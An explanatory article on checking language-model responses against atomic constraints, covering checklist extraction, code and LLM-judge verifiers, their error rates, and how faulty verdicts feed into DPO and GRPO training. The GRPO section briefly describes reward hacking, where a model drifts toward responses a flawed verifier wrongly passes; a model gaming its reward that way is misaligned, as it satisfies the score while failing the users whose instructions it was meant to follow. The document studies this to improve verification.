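# Checking Model Responses Against Atomic Constraints, and How Reliable the Checks Are as a Training Signal

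## What atomic constraints are and how a response is checked against them

Users of language models often make several demands in one request, such as asking for a summary of an article that is under 100 words, uses bullet points and keeps a friendly tone. Researchers who study instruction following split such a request into atomic constraints, which are single requirements that a response either meets or does not, and check the response against each one. A short program can check some constraints, while a second language model judges those that depend on meaning. The method was first used to score models, but since about 2024 developers have also used the verdicts to train them. A wrong verdict can therefore affect a model's behaviour as well as its ranking.

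*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing such verdicts, includes an example short enough to check by eye. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences, made of valid words, without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree."

| Constraint | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two sentences | yes | There are two |
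| No letter "e" | no | "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain it |
| Correct grammar and valid words | yes | Both sentences are ordinary English |

The response meets two of the three constraints, so it scores 2/3 when each constraint is counted separately, but 0 when the instruction is counted as a whole, because the user asked for all three things together.

The three rows form the checklist for this instruction. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) requires every item on such a list to be a yes/no question about a given response, and the response to be acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. Few checklists meet the second requirement. For example, "Sunlight glows. Sunlight glows." would pass all three rows above, but few people would consider it an acceptable response.

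A hard constraint is one that a program can check. The ban on "e" is the easiest to check, and the sentence count is nearly as easy once someone has defined how the program recognises the end of a sentence. Grammar is a soft constraint because checking it requires a judgement about language that a few lines of code cannot make. The boundary between hard and soft depends on how much code people are willing to write. *VerIF* (2025), a training method, treats only length, format and keyword constraints as hard and uses a model to check the rest. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) includes code for much more unusual requirements, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

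A verifier is any code or model that takes a response and a constraint and returns a verdict. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to do this. Many systems use both code and models. For example, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses rules to check hard constraints and an LLM judge to check soft ones.

A yes/no check also needs a rule for near misses. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts any deviation as a failure. If an instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one of them runs to two sentences, the answer is no. Lee and colleagues allow a third label, "partial". Most training methods have no middle value for a single constraint, so borderline cases are marked as either met or unmet.

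### Two ways to add up the verdicts

Take N instructions, where instruction *i* has *mᵢ* constraints, and let *rᵢⱼ* be 1 if the response meets constraint *j* of instruction *i* and 0 if it does not. The two standard scores are

$$\text{constraint-level accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

$$\text{instruction-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} r_{ij}$$

A single failure brings the product in the second formula to 0, so the gap between the two scores tends to widen as checklists get longer. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, meets all five constraints on a checklist only 59% of the time. The gap appears even with short checklists. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 met 83.6% of individual constraints but met all the constraints in a prompt only 76.9%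 of the time. For Google's PaLM 2 Small, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

Papers name these scores inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an "instruction", so their "inst-level" accuracy is constraint-level accuracy, and their "prompt-level" accuracy is instruction-level accuracy. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "hard satisfaction rate" for the all-or-nothing score and "soft satisfaction rate" for the share of constraints met. These terms are unrelated to the distinction between hard and soft constraints.

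Because the first formula pools all constraints, instructions with long checklists count for more. In Qin and colleagues' data, the harder half of the instructions supplies 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, or 69% of the weight. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the share of constraints met for each response separately. This per-response share matters for training, which requires a score for each response rather than an average over a benchmark.

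### When the verifier is wrong

All of these scores depend on correct verdicts. Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, usually from human annotators. Each comparison has four possible outcomes, and "positive" here means the verifier passed the response.

| | Verifier passes it | Verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Response meets the constraint | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
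| Response violates the constraint | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

False positives and false negatives affect the scores differently. Suppose a judge overlooks the letter "e" in the fox sentence. That false positive raises the constraint score from 2/3 to 1 and the instruction score from 0 to 1. If the judge instead spots the "e" but wrongly marks the grammar as faulty, the constraint score drops to 1/3, while the instruction score correctly stays at 0. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier work for the view that false positives often do more damage than false negatives in reinforcement learning.

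Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this difference. It also makes verifiers look better than they are, because models meet most of the constraints they receive. Suppose a set of responses meets 85 of 100 constraints and violates 15. A verifier that says yes to everything is 85% accurate but catches no violations. A second verifier that catches 12 of the 15 violations and wrongly fails 12 of the 85 met constraints is also 85% accurate.

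The remedy is to report how well the verifier handles violations in particular. Three figures do this:

- Precision for the violated class is TN / (TN + FN): of the constraints that the verifier failed, the share that the response really violated.
- Recall for the violated class is TN / (TN + FP): of the real violations, the share that the verifier caught.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

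The second verifier has a precision of 50%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.62. The verifier that always outputs yes has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the share of constraints that were met. Of the 653 constraint labels in MCJudgeBench, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". Answering "yes" every time would give 85.0% accuracy, and the most accurate judge that Lee and colleagues tested reached 85.8%. The imbalance is milder in IF-RewardBench, where responses meet 74.6% of constraints, and Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for met and violated constraints.

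### From benchmark to training label

The modern form of code checking dates from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues at Google, who wanted to avoid the cost of human graders and the unknown errors of model graders. They wrote programs to check 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words, JSON output and a ban on commas, and built 541 prompts that use them. Each prompt started as a base request with one to three constraints attached. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. IFEval has a strict and a loose version of each score because the checks still have edge cases.

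Code cannot check whether a text sounds like Shakespeare, so other groups used model judges. FollowBench, also from 2023, has 820 instructions and adds constraints one at a time, up to five, to find where a model starts to fail. Jiang and colleagues used rules to check closed-ended answers. For open-ended tasks, they used GPT-4 and showed it each earlier version of the instruction so that it could identify the constraint added at each step.

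InFoBench argues for splitting an instruction into separate requirements before judging a response. Qin and colleagues wrote 500 instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions and called constraint-level accuracy the "decomposed requirements following ratio". For 50 of the instructions, three experts first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and then answered the separate questions. Their agreement on which of two responses was better, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions. This is decent evidence that narrow questions are easier to agree on, though the sample is small and the experts always answered the questions after they were already familiar with the responses.

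The same study helps explain why model judges spread so quickly. The expert labels cost $1,416, while GPT-4's cost $19.40 and matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time. That figure is overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-4 caught.

Some constraints depend on others. For example, an instruction may ask for a description in English if a painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it does not. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built ComplexBench around such cases, with 1,150 instructions and 5,306 questions. They recorded which questions depend on which others. If a response takes the wrong branch, every question about the correct branch gets a "no", regardless of its individual verdict.

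The checks in IFEval and InFoBench need no reference answer, so they can run on any response to their instruction, including one a model has just generated, and code checks take almost no compute. This makes them an obvious source of training labels. A checklist ties a response's score to things the user asked for. The usual alternative is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give a response one overall score, and that score can reflect qualities that have little to do with the request.

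The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) attached IFEval's constraint templates to new prompts and used a Python program to decide which responses were correct. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) also had language models write the checking functions. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which a checking function replaces the reward model and returns pass or fail.

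One cost appeared soon afterwards. By mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some of them very small. Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 58 new types of code-checkable constraint, a benchmark they named IFBench, and models as strong as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Their explanation is that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. (Peng et al.'s reward test, a different dataset that also came out under the name IFBench, tests which of two responses a verifier prefers.)

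### Preference pairs, DPO and GRPO

There are two main ways to train a model on verdicts. The first uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same instruction, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The response about the fox and the lone tree could be the rejected one, and a version that ends "A fox hops by a tall oak" could be the chosen one because it has no "e" anywhere.

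Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the model before training), σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model near the reference. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, but the loss doesn't account for how much better the chosen response is or how confident the verifier was. A pair with swapped labels therefore pushes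 the model toward the worse response. This push may grow during training, because DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model's current ranking contradicts the label. Standard DPO fixes the pairs before training starts, so labeling errors remain in the data throughout.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several responses to one prompt, a verifier or reward model scores each of them, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

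$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes four responses to the instruction about the letter "e", and only one meets all three constraints. With an all-or-nothing reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the good response and −0.58 for each of the others. If the verifier wrongly passes one of the bad responses, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then reinforces the good response much less, and reinforces the wrongly passed one equally. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is one reason to reward the share of constraints met instead. GRPO also uses the verifier throughout training, on responses that the model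 has only just learned to write, so the model can drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly passes. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the verifier's score rises but the responses don't follow the instruction any better.

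## How an instruction is split into constraints, and what gets lost

A verifier can only check what is on the checklist, so a response can miss a requirement that the list leaves out and still get full marks. If the list includes something the user never asked for, good responses lose marks for leaving it out. A model can extract a checklist from an existing instruction, or developers can start with a simple request and add constraints to it, so that they have the list before the full instruction.

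### Extracting a checklist from an instruction

An advantage of extraction is that it works on requests people really make. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CRITIC*, needed checklists for 55,000 user instructions to train a judge model. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write the lists, then fine-tuned another model on them to generate checklists. One of their example instructions asks how college students can promote traditional culture. The answer should make three logically connected points of at most 12 words each, starting with "First", "Second" and "Third". The generator splits this into five constraints, one of which is "answer the question".

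The prompt for DeepSeek-R1 requires each constraint to be a verbatim excerpt from the instruction, which makes it harder for the model to invent or misstate a requirement. The excerpts may not overlap or depend on one another. The basic task counts as a constraint, but background information, source texts and examples do not.

In a manual check of 1,000 of the generator's outputs, 99.29% of the constraints and 97.50% of the whole checklists were correct. The constraint figure doesn't account for omissions, because it covers only the constraints that were listed. The checklist figure would account for them if the inspectors marked incomplete lists as incorrect, but Wen and colleagues don't define "correct".

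Omissions seem to have contributed little to the count. In a later quality check on the same project, 70 samples contained 353 constraints, or about five each. If 0.71% of constraints are wrong and the errors are independent, about 96.5% of five-item lists will contain no wrong item. The reported 97.50% is slightly higher, so wrong items alone could explain all the faulty lists. Either the generator almost never omitted a constraint, or the inspectors didn't count omissions.

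IF-RewardBench has the same first author, but its checklists went through much more human checking. Wen and colleagues took existing lists from other benchmarks where they could and had language models draft the rest, and annotators then revised every list by hand. Their guideline names five faults:

- vague items, such as "your response must be correct"
- omissions
- constraints from earlier in a conversation that no longer apply
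- fabricated constraints
- wrong paraphrases, such as "unordered list" for "ordered list"

The guideline explicitly targets omissions, but it doesn't give an error rate, so it can't show whether 97.50% is too high. The material is also harder, because more than half of the 842 instructions come with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) or earlier turns of conversation, and a constraint may be several messages back. Even so, annotators who start from a finished list may overlook what is missing from it. It would be a better test of omissions if they wrote their own list first and then compared the two.

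A less direct way to measure extraction is to change the extractor and keep everything else fixed. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric, a weighted checklist, for each prompt. They then replaced GPT-5 with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and kept the same judge. On RewardBench v2, which tests how well a scorer ranks responses, the score from rubrics alone fell from 77.0 to 75.0. The score for precise instruction following fell from 54.4 to 51.3, while mathematics and safety improved slightly. The choice of extractor alone can therefore change the final score by a few points, though some of the drop may be due to the team having developed its rubric-writing prompt around GPT-5's output.

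### Building an instruction around a known list

Building an instruction by adding constraints to a simple request removes the need to extract them later. The oldest method, used by IFEval, takes the constraints from a fixed set of templates. Newer pipelines have a language model write them, which gives more variety.

Adding constraints makes the instructions less realistic. In one of IF-Critic's examples, the original request is for a clear explanation of how a machine learning model is built. The expanded version, which few users would write, requires five stages, special symbols for the sub-steps, a cooking analogy in every stage, no formulas or code, the second person throughout, and three common mistakes marked with a triangle.

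The list is also usually incomplete, because it covers only the constraints added to the original prompt. If a developer adds "no commas" to "write an essay about dogs" and checks only for commas, a comma-free essay about cats passes. A checklist extracted from the full instruction, like IF-Critic's, would include the essay's topic.

Constraints picked from a menu or generated by a model may also make no sense together. *Fine-Grained Constraint Generation-Verification for Improved Instruction-Following* (Liang, Hou and Wang, 2025) therefore uses a language model to check whether each synthetic instruction is legitimate before verifying responses to it.

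Back-translation avoids some of these problems by starting from a response. Developers take an existing answer, ask which constraints it happens to satisfy, and write those into the instruction. Crab, a 2024 dataset by Qi and colleagues, works this way. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, use a related method to build 30,000 examples, many with far more constraints than earlier datasets had:

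1. Nine programs measure properties of an existing response, such as its length, format and keywords, and templates turn the measurements into constraints.
2. A language model proposes softer constraints, such as tone or emotion, and a filter drops any that the response doesn't meet.
3. Language models choose a coherent subset and work it into the original instruction. Several models write versions, and a vote picks the best one.
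4. Several models answer the new instruction, and another vote picks the response to keep.

In principle, back-translation guarantees that the constraints don't contradict each other, because one response meets them all. Templates lack this guarantee. It depends on how well the filter works, and Guo and colleagues still use the selection step to keep out contradictory requirements. Back-translation can't show that anyone would have wanted these constraints. A response may happen to have 190 words, and the new instruction then includes the constraint "no more than 200".

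Rewriting an instruction can also make its constraint list inaccurate. The trained model sees the rewritten instruction, while the verifier uses the original list. If the rewrite drops or softens a constraint, the verifier will fail responses for breaking a rule that their instruction no longer contains. For this reason, Guo and colleagues make completeness one of the criteria in their vote, but a vote between models provides less certainty than a known list seems to offer.

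### How constraints combine

A flat checklist assumes that every item applies and that the items don't affect each other. ComplexBench calls this composition "And" and adds two more. In a Chain, the response has to complete several tasks in order, such as giving the year the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then the background, and then its influence. In a Selection, a condition decides which constraints apply. All three can be nested inside one another.

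Flat lists fail most clearly on selection. Suppose a user pastes in a poem and writes, "Rewrite this text. If it is a poem, make it rhyme; otherwise, use bullet points." An extractor that ignores the condition produces two items, "it rhymes" and "it uses bullet points".

| Response | Rhymes | Uses bullets | Share met | All met | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed poem | yes | no | 1/2 | no | yes |
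| Unrhymed bullet list | no | yes | 1/2 | no | no |
| Rhymed bullet list | yes | yes | 2/2 | yes | doubtful, as the bullets belong to the other branch |

Every individual verdict in the table is right, but the scores are wrong. The good response fails the all-or-nothing test and ties with the response that does the opposite of what the user asked. The hybrid response scores highest, so training on these scores would reward a model for following both branches at once.

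The correct rule keeps the condition. With *P* for "the text is a poem", *R* for "it rhymes" and *B* for "it uses bullets", it is

$$(P \rightarrow R) \land (\lnot P \rightarrow B)$$

An arrow statement is true whenever its condition is false, so for a poem the second half is automatically true. The rhymed poem now scores 2/2 and the unrhymed bullet list 1/2. All-or-nothing scoring separates the two correctly, but scoring by the share of constraints met still gives the bullet list half a mark for a condition that never applied. Removing the inactive branch before scoring fixes this, so the poem scores 1/1 and the bullet list 0/1. NSVIF, a verifier built for constraint checking, also uses logic formulas.

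That repair works because the condition depends on the user's text. In one of IF-Critic's synthetic instructions, the condition depends on the response instead. The instruction asks for a conversation in which two students go to a restaurant and then plan to see a film, which should be a kung fu film if the restaurant is Chinese and an animated one if it serves sushi. Nobody can settle the checklist until the response has been written.

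ComplexBench's dependency rule can handle such cases, and it also applies beyond branches. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), a study of how reasoning affects instruction following, notes that under this rule, failing any prerequisite means failing everything that depends on it. Suppose two later steps in a chain depend on the first, and a response gets only the first one wrong. It scores 2/3 on a flat list and 0/3 under this rule. The rule brings the score closer to the instruction's logic, but it also magnifies verifier errors, since wrongly failing the first step would also fail the two later steps, even if they were correct.

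Few benchmarks account for how constraints combine when they score responses. According to a comparison in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), IFEval contains only And and averages the results, while CELLO includes Chain but still averages. In ComplexBench, 59% of the instructions involve Chain, Selection or both, but that share reflects the benchmark's design and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users write conditions. Chain and Selection are also harder to check. In IF-RewardBench, judge models were less accurate on them than on simpler constraints, even with checklists that humans had corrected.

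### Requirements that are unstated, ambiguous or in conflict

Verbatim extraction misses requirements that the user left unstated. Someone who asks for an email to their landlord about a broken boiler probably wants it to be polite, even though the request doesn't say so. Weng and colleagues let GPT-5 go beyond the wording, and their prompt favours criteria that separate good responses from merely acceptable ones. This can capture unstated requirements, but it can also add preferences that the user doesn't have.

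Even these freer lists seem to miss something. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, rubrics alone scored 77.0 on RewardBench v2, a single overall mark out of ten scored 80.0, and the two together scored 84.7. A weaker judge did better with rubrics (72.2) than with the overall mark (66.3), but again did best with both (76.5). Weng and colleagues argue that scoring criteria one by one misses how the parts of a response work together. That is plausible, though averaging two noisy scores often helps even when both measure the same thing.

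In the question about traditional culture, it is unclear whether the word "First" counts towards the 12-word limit. Ambiguity like this is harder to study because researchers tend to remove it. Wen and colleagues excluded ambiguous and inconsistent instructions from IF-RewardBench by hand. For IF-Critic, they had language models grade the quality of instructions and reserve the top grade for clear and complete ones. Extraction is probably less accurate on the instructions that these filters removed.

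An extractor can resolve some conflicts between constraints, but only if it knows which instruction takes priority. In one IF-RewardBench case, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points and at least two words in capitals, while the user asks for exactly five bullet points and no words in capitals. An extractor that copied every constraint would produce a list that no response could satisfy. The benchmark gives priority to the system prompt, so its checklist contains only the system prompt's constraints.

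Without that list, most judges got such cases backwards. Wen and colleagues compared judges' overall rankings with the correct ones on the subset with frequent conflicts, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.47 and GLM-4.6 scored −0.57, because they tended to favor the user. The best score, from GPT-5-mini, was only 0.21. Whoever writes the checklist therefore settles the conflict before judging begins, and an extractor that applied the wrong priority would introduce that mistake into every verdict.

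### Lists that are too long or too short

*Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly what makes a checklist good. Let *A* be the set of acceptable responses and *C* the checklist. A constraint is necessary if every response in *A* meets it, so an unnecessary constraint excludes some acceptable responses. The checklist is sufficient if every response that meets all of *C* belongs to *A*, so an insufficient checklist lets some unacceptable responses through.

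This holds for all-or-nothing scoring. When a response only needs to meet a certain share of the constraints, an unnecessary constraint can also help bad responses pass. In one of their cases, a user dislikes physical sports and asks for team-building ideas. One of the four constraints, creative collaboration, is optional. A proposal for a "Team Sports Day" meets two of the four, enough to pass at a threshold of one half. Without the optional constraint, it meets one of three and fails.

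Their audit uses counterexamples to find unnecessary constraints and missing ones. To test whether a constraint is necessary, a model writes a response that breaks it and meets all the others. If a judge accepts the response, the audit deletes the constraint. To find missing constraints, the model tries to write a response that meets the whole list but goes against the user's preference or a reference answer. If the judge rejects that response, the audit adds constraints to exclude it.

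Li and colleagues tried the audit on two existing evaluation methods, using 200 responses from a test of whether models respect a user's stated preferences.

| | ExPerT | PREF |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints per list before the audit | 8.23 | 5.11 |
| Removed / added per list | 1.78 / 0.22 | 1.51 / 0.05 |
| Good responses rejected, before → after | 96% → 94% | 2% → 3% |
| Bad responses accepted, before → after | 4% → 4% | 100% → 89% |

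The audit removed many constraints and added very few, but PREF's results suggest that omissions are not rare. Every bad response passed PREF's lists before the audit, and 89% still passed afterwards. The lists relied on generic criteria that almost any competent answer meets, and the audit rarely added the missing constraints. It makes only two attempts to write each counterexample and leaves the list unchanged if both fail. Unnecessary items are easier to find because they are already on the list and can be tested.

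Despite these benefits, both methods became worse at ranking good responses above bad ones. AUC, the chance of ranking such a pair correctly, fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for PREF and from 0.53 to 0.45 for ExPerT. Li and colleagues attribute this to unstable judges. That explanation fits PREF, whose judge repeated only 77% of its verdicts when it saw the same criteria again, but ExPerT's judge repeated 99.8%. When the verdicts on the remaining constraints were held fixed, PREF's AUC rose to 0.84 and ExPerT's stayed at 0.53.

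The method doesn't yet carry over to general instruction following. It needs a stated preference and a reference answer, which most requests lack. It also used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the counterexamples, verify them and judge whether they were acceptable. If the model overlooks a requirement when writing, it may well overlook it again when judging.

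## Checking constraints with rules and generated code

Even with a perfect checklist, each hard constraint needs a program to check whether a response meets it. The program always returns the same result for the same text, but that result can still be wrong, because someone has to turn an English sentence into exact rules, and most sentences can be turned into rules in more than one way.

### The choices inside a simple check

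The simplified code below has two checks, one for a limit of seven words and one for the ban on "e" from the fox example.

```
at_most_7_words(response):
    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    return count(words) <= 7

no_letter_e(response):
    return "e" not in lowercase(response)
```

The word limit depends on what the program treats as a word. Take the sentence "A well-known fox – it's 3 years old."

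| Rule | Count | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anything between spaces | 8 | The dash counts as a word |
| Any unbroken run of letters or digits | 9 | "well-known" and "it's" count as two words each |
| What most readers would count | 7 | |

Most readers would say the sentence keeps to the limit, but a program using either of the first two rules would fail it.

Counting sentences is also hard. A program that splits text at full stops finds two sentences in "Dr. Fox hops by." The check for the letter "e" converts text to lower case because it would otherwise miss the capital in "Eight". It still accepts "café", because "é" is a different character.

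Whoever writes the code must also decide in advance how to treat markup and introductions. If the program splits text at spaces, the dash in front of a bullet point counts as a word. If a model writes "Here are two sentences:" before the sentences themselves, a response that otherwise complies fails because that line contains e's. Whether the ban covers the introduction depends on what the user meant.

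### Strict and loose checking

IFEval's strict check runs on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can be too harsh. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last sentence in bold. The asterisks for bold break the match, so the check returns a false negative.

Their loose check makes up to three edits before checking. It can remove the asterisks used for bold and italics, drop the first line (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:") and drop the last line (to skip endings like "Hope it helps."). Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions of the response, including the original. The constraint counts as met if any version passes:

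$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \text{Any}\big(\text{strict}(T_t(r), c)\ \text{for}\ t = 1, \dots, 8\big)$$

Here *r* is the response, *c* is the constraint and *T_t* is one of the eight combinations of edits. One combination leaves the response unchanged, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

Checking altered versions of a response creates new false positives. Zhou and colleagues give a word count as an example. If the limit is 100 words, a 104-word response passes once the program drops a six-word first line. The formula also allows each constraint to be met by a different version. Suppose the same instruction requires a title on the first line. The response gets credit for the title in the full version and for its length in the version without the title, although no single version meets both constraints.

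On IFEval, switching from strict to loose checking raised instruction-level accuracy by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for PaLM 2 Small. These gains include both corrected false negatives and new false positives, and Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* highlights a score of more than 90% on IFEval, but this is a loose constraint-level score, and the same model's strict score was 86.7%.

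### Bugs in published checks

IFEval has been public since 2023, so other researchers have had time to find its faults. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, reviewed the benchmark by hand, used reports from other users, and listed the prompts they had to repair. The list contains 49 of the 541 prompts. In 29 of them the fault is minor: the check for all-capital or all-lowercase text also requires English, which the prompt doesn't mention. The other 20, or 3.7% of the benchmark, include more serious faults:

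- One prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the check requires fewer than six. Every verdict on this constraint is therefore wrong. Five prompts contradict their checks' settings.
- Six prompts contain constraints that no response can meet together. One asks the model to repeat a request that contains commas and to use no commas.
- One prompt asks for at least five sections, but the check requires exactly five, so a response with six sections fails.

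They also found a check that could count only the letters a to z, although the prompt asked for at least four "#" characters. Faults in a few per cent of prompts mattered little when GPT-4 scored 77%, but they matter more now that leading models score around 96%, because the share of faulty prompts is about as large as the remaining gap to 100%.

Dong and colleagues often fixed a mismatch by changing the prompt to fit the code. For example, the prompt about the letter "o" now asks for fewer than six o's. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer who runs the same checks on real users' requests can't rewrite those requests.

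Audits of newer checks are small and have mostly found false negatives. For *CAPITU* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a person judged 100 cases without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with the program on 92, and in the other eight the program had wrongly rejected a compliant response. Five of these errors came from a bullet-list check that required a randomly chosen minimum number of items, which didn't match the prompt's wording. Another came from an incomplete list of connecting words. *CAPITU* estimates that repairs would raise most models' strict scores by one or two points, which seems low for eight errors in 100 unless the sample overrepresented difficult checks.

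*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared the verdicts of 19 checks with labels from people who had not seen those verdicts. The comparison exposed a bug that caused the opening line of a code block to be counted as a short title. After the bug was fixed, 18 checks matched the human labels perfectly. The other check, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses. Each check was compared on only 15 to 31 responses, so a perfect match is weak evidence that a check is reliable. A check that is wrong 18% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 15 out of 15 right.

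In *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 16 handwritten constraints, used GPT-4 to extend the set to about 60, and paired each one with a Python function. They say the functions are as accurate as human judgement. That is believable for a keyword, but their constraints also cover topics and active or passive voice, which a short function can only approximate.

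### How models write and filter the checks

Writing checks by hand limits the number of constraint types. AutoIF, the method in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, has a language model write them instead:

1. People write a small set of instructions with one atomic constraint each, and a model rewrites them into a larger set.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several checking functions and several test cases.
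3. The pipeline keeps a function only if it runs and is right on more than half of the tests. It keeps a test only if more than half of the functions get it right. An instruction needs at least one surviving function and one surviving test.
4. The model translates each function back into an instruction. A second model, trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, compares this with the original. The pipeline discards the instruction if the two contradict each other.
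5. The pipeline attaches the remaining instructions to real user queries, samples several responses to each, and keeps those that pass more than half of the functions.
6. The model rates how well query, instruction and response fit together on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pipeline drops anything below 8. This removes combinations such as a news article in two words.

Step 3 measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose an instruction asks for the word "river" exactly twice. Simple code counts the letters "river" wherever they occur, including inside "driver". If most of the functions do this, they will fail a correct test that contains "driver", and the filter will discard the test rather than the functions.

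Back-translation can also miss errors that don't create a contradiction with the original instruction. If the instruction asks for a question at the end of every paragraph and the code checks only the last paragraph, the back-translated instruction will be "end with a question". This follows from the original, so the overly lenient function passes. A function that adds a requirement can pass too, because the addition often doesn't contradict the original.

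The filters improve the data. A Qwen2-7B model trained with all of them reached 57.9% loose constraint-level accuracy on IFEval. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points without the mutual filtering of functions and tests, by 2.4 without the quality ratings, by 1.7 without back-translation, and by 3.8 without any of them. However, these are differences in the trained model's performance, so they don't show how many of the surviving functions are correct.

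*Self-play with Execution Feedback* also links data quality to the coding skill of the model that generates the data. When GPT-4 replaced Qwen2-72B as the generator, the trained model's loose instruction-level accuracy rose from 44.7% to 59.3%. GPT-4 is the better programmer, but it also wrote the instructions and responses and produced two and a half times as many fine-tuning examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better checks rather than better text or more data.

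### One function for each constraint

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents CRPL, a method in which DeepSeek-V3.1 extracts the constraints that code can check and writes a separate function for each. The extraction prompt forbids inferred requirements and warns against splitting too finely, so "exactly two paragraphs, separated with a divider" stays a single constraint. Each function must run and score above 80% on six tests written by a language model. Otherwise the model writes a new one. As with instruction-level accuracy, a response counts as correct only if it passes every function.

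Li and colleagues argue that the alternative, a single function for the whole instruction, often fails to check all the constraints properly. Separate functions also allow more tests per constraint. If each function gets six tests, an instruction with five constraints gets six tests per constraint with separate functions, but only about one with a single function. On a set of IFEval responses, the separate functions wrongly failed 15 of 81 compliant responses and the single functions wrongly failed 34, and neither kind passed a response that violated a constraint.

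Splitting the code means the checks can't account for interactions between constraints, because the prompt tells the model to ignore every other constraint when it writes each function. If an instruction asks for the request to be repeated word for word and then answered in lower case, a separate lower-case check will fail every response that correctly repeats a capital letter.

### How much six tests guarantee

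Five correct results out of six make 83%, so a function can get one test wrong and still qualify. The failed test may be the only one that covers an awkward case. If *p* is the chance that a function gets any one test right, and the tests are independent, its chance of qualifying is

$$p^6 + 6p^5(1-p)$$

A function that is right 95% of the time qualifies 97% of the time, but one that is right 70% of the time still qualifies 42% of the time. If the model regenerates functions and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that at least one qualifies rises to about 80% over three attempts. A function that rejects everything also qualifies if five of the six tests are violations.

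These calculations assume that the tests are right. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to generate the functions. They describe the tests as LLM-generated but name no other model, so the same model probably wrote both. In the earlier example about traditional culture, it was unclear whether "First" counts towards a 12-word limit. If the model leaves "First" out of the count in the function, it may well do the same in the tests, and the function can score six out of six. More tests from the same model wouldn't necessarily help.

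*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar weakness in programming, where model-written tests tend to reflect the mistakes that models make. Tests built mainly from model-generated data missed far more bugs in human-written code than in model-written code.

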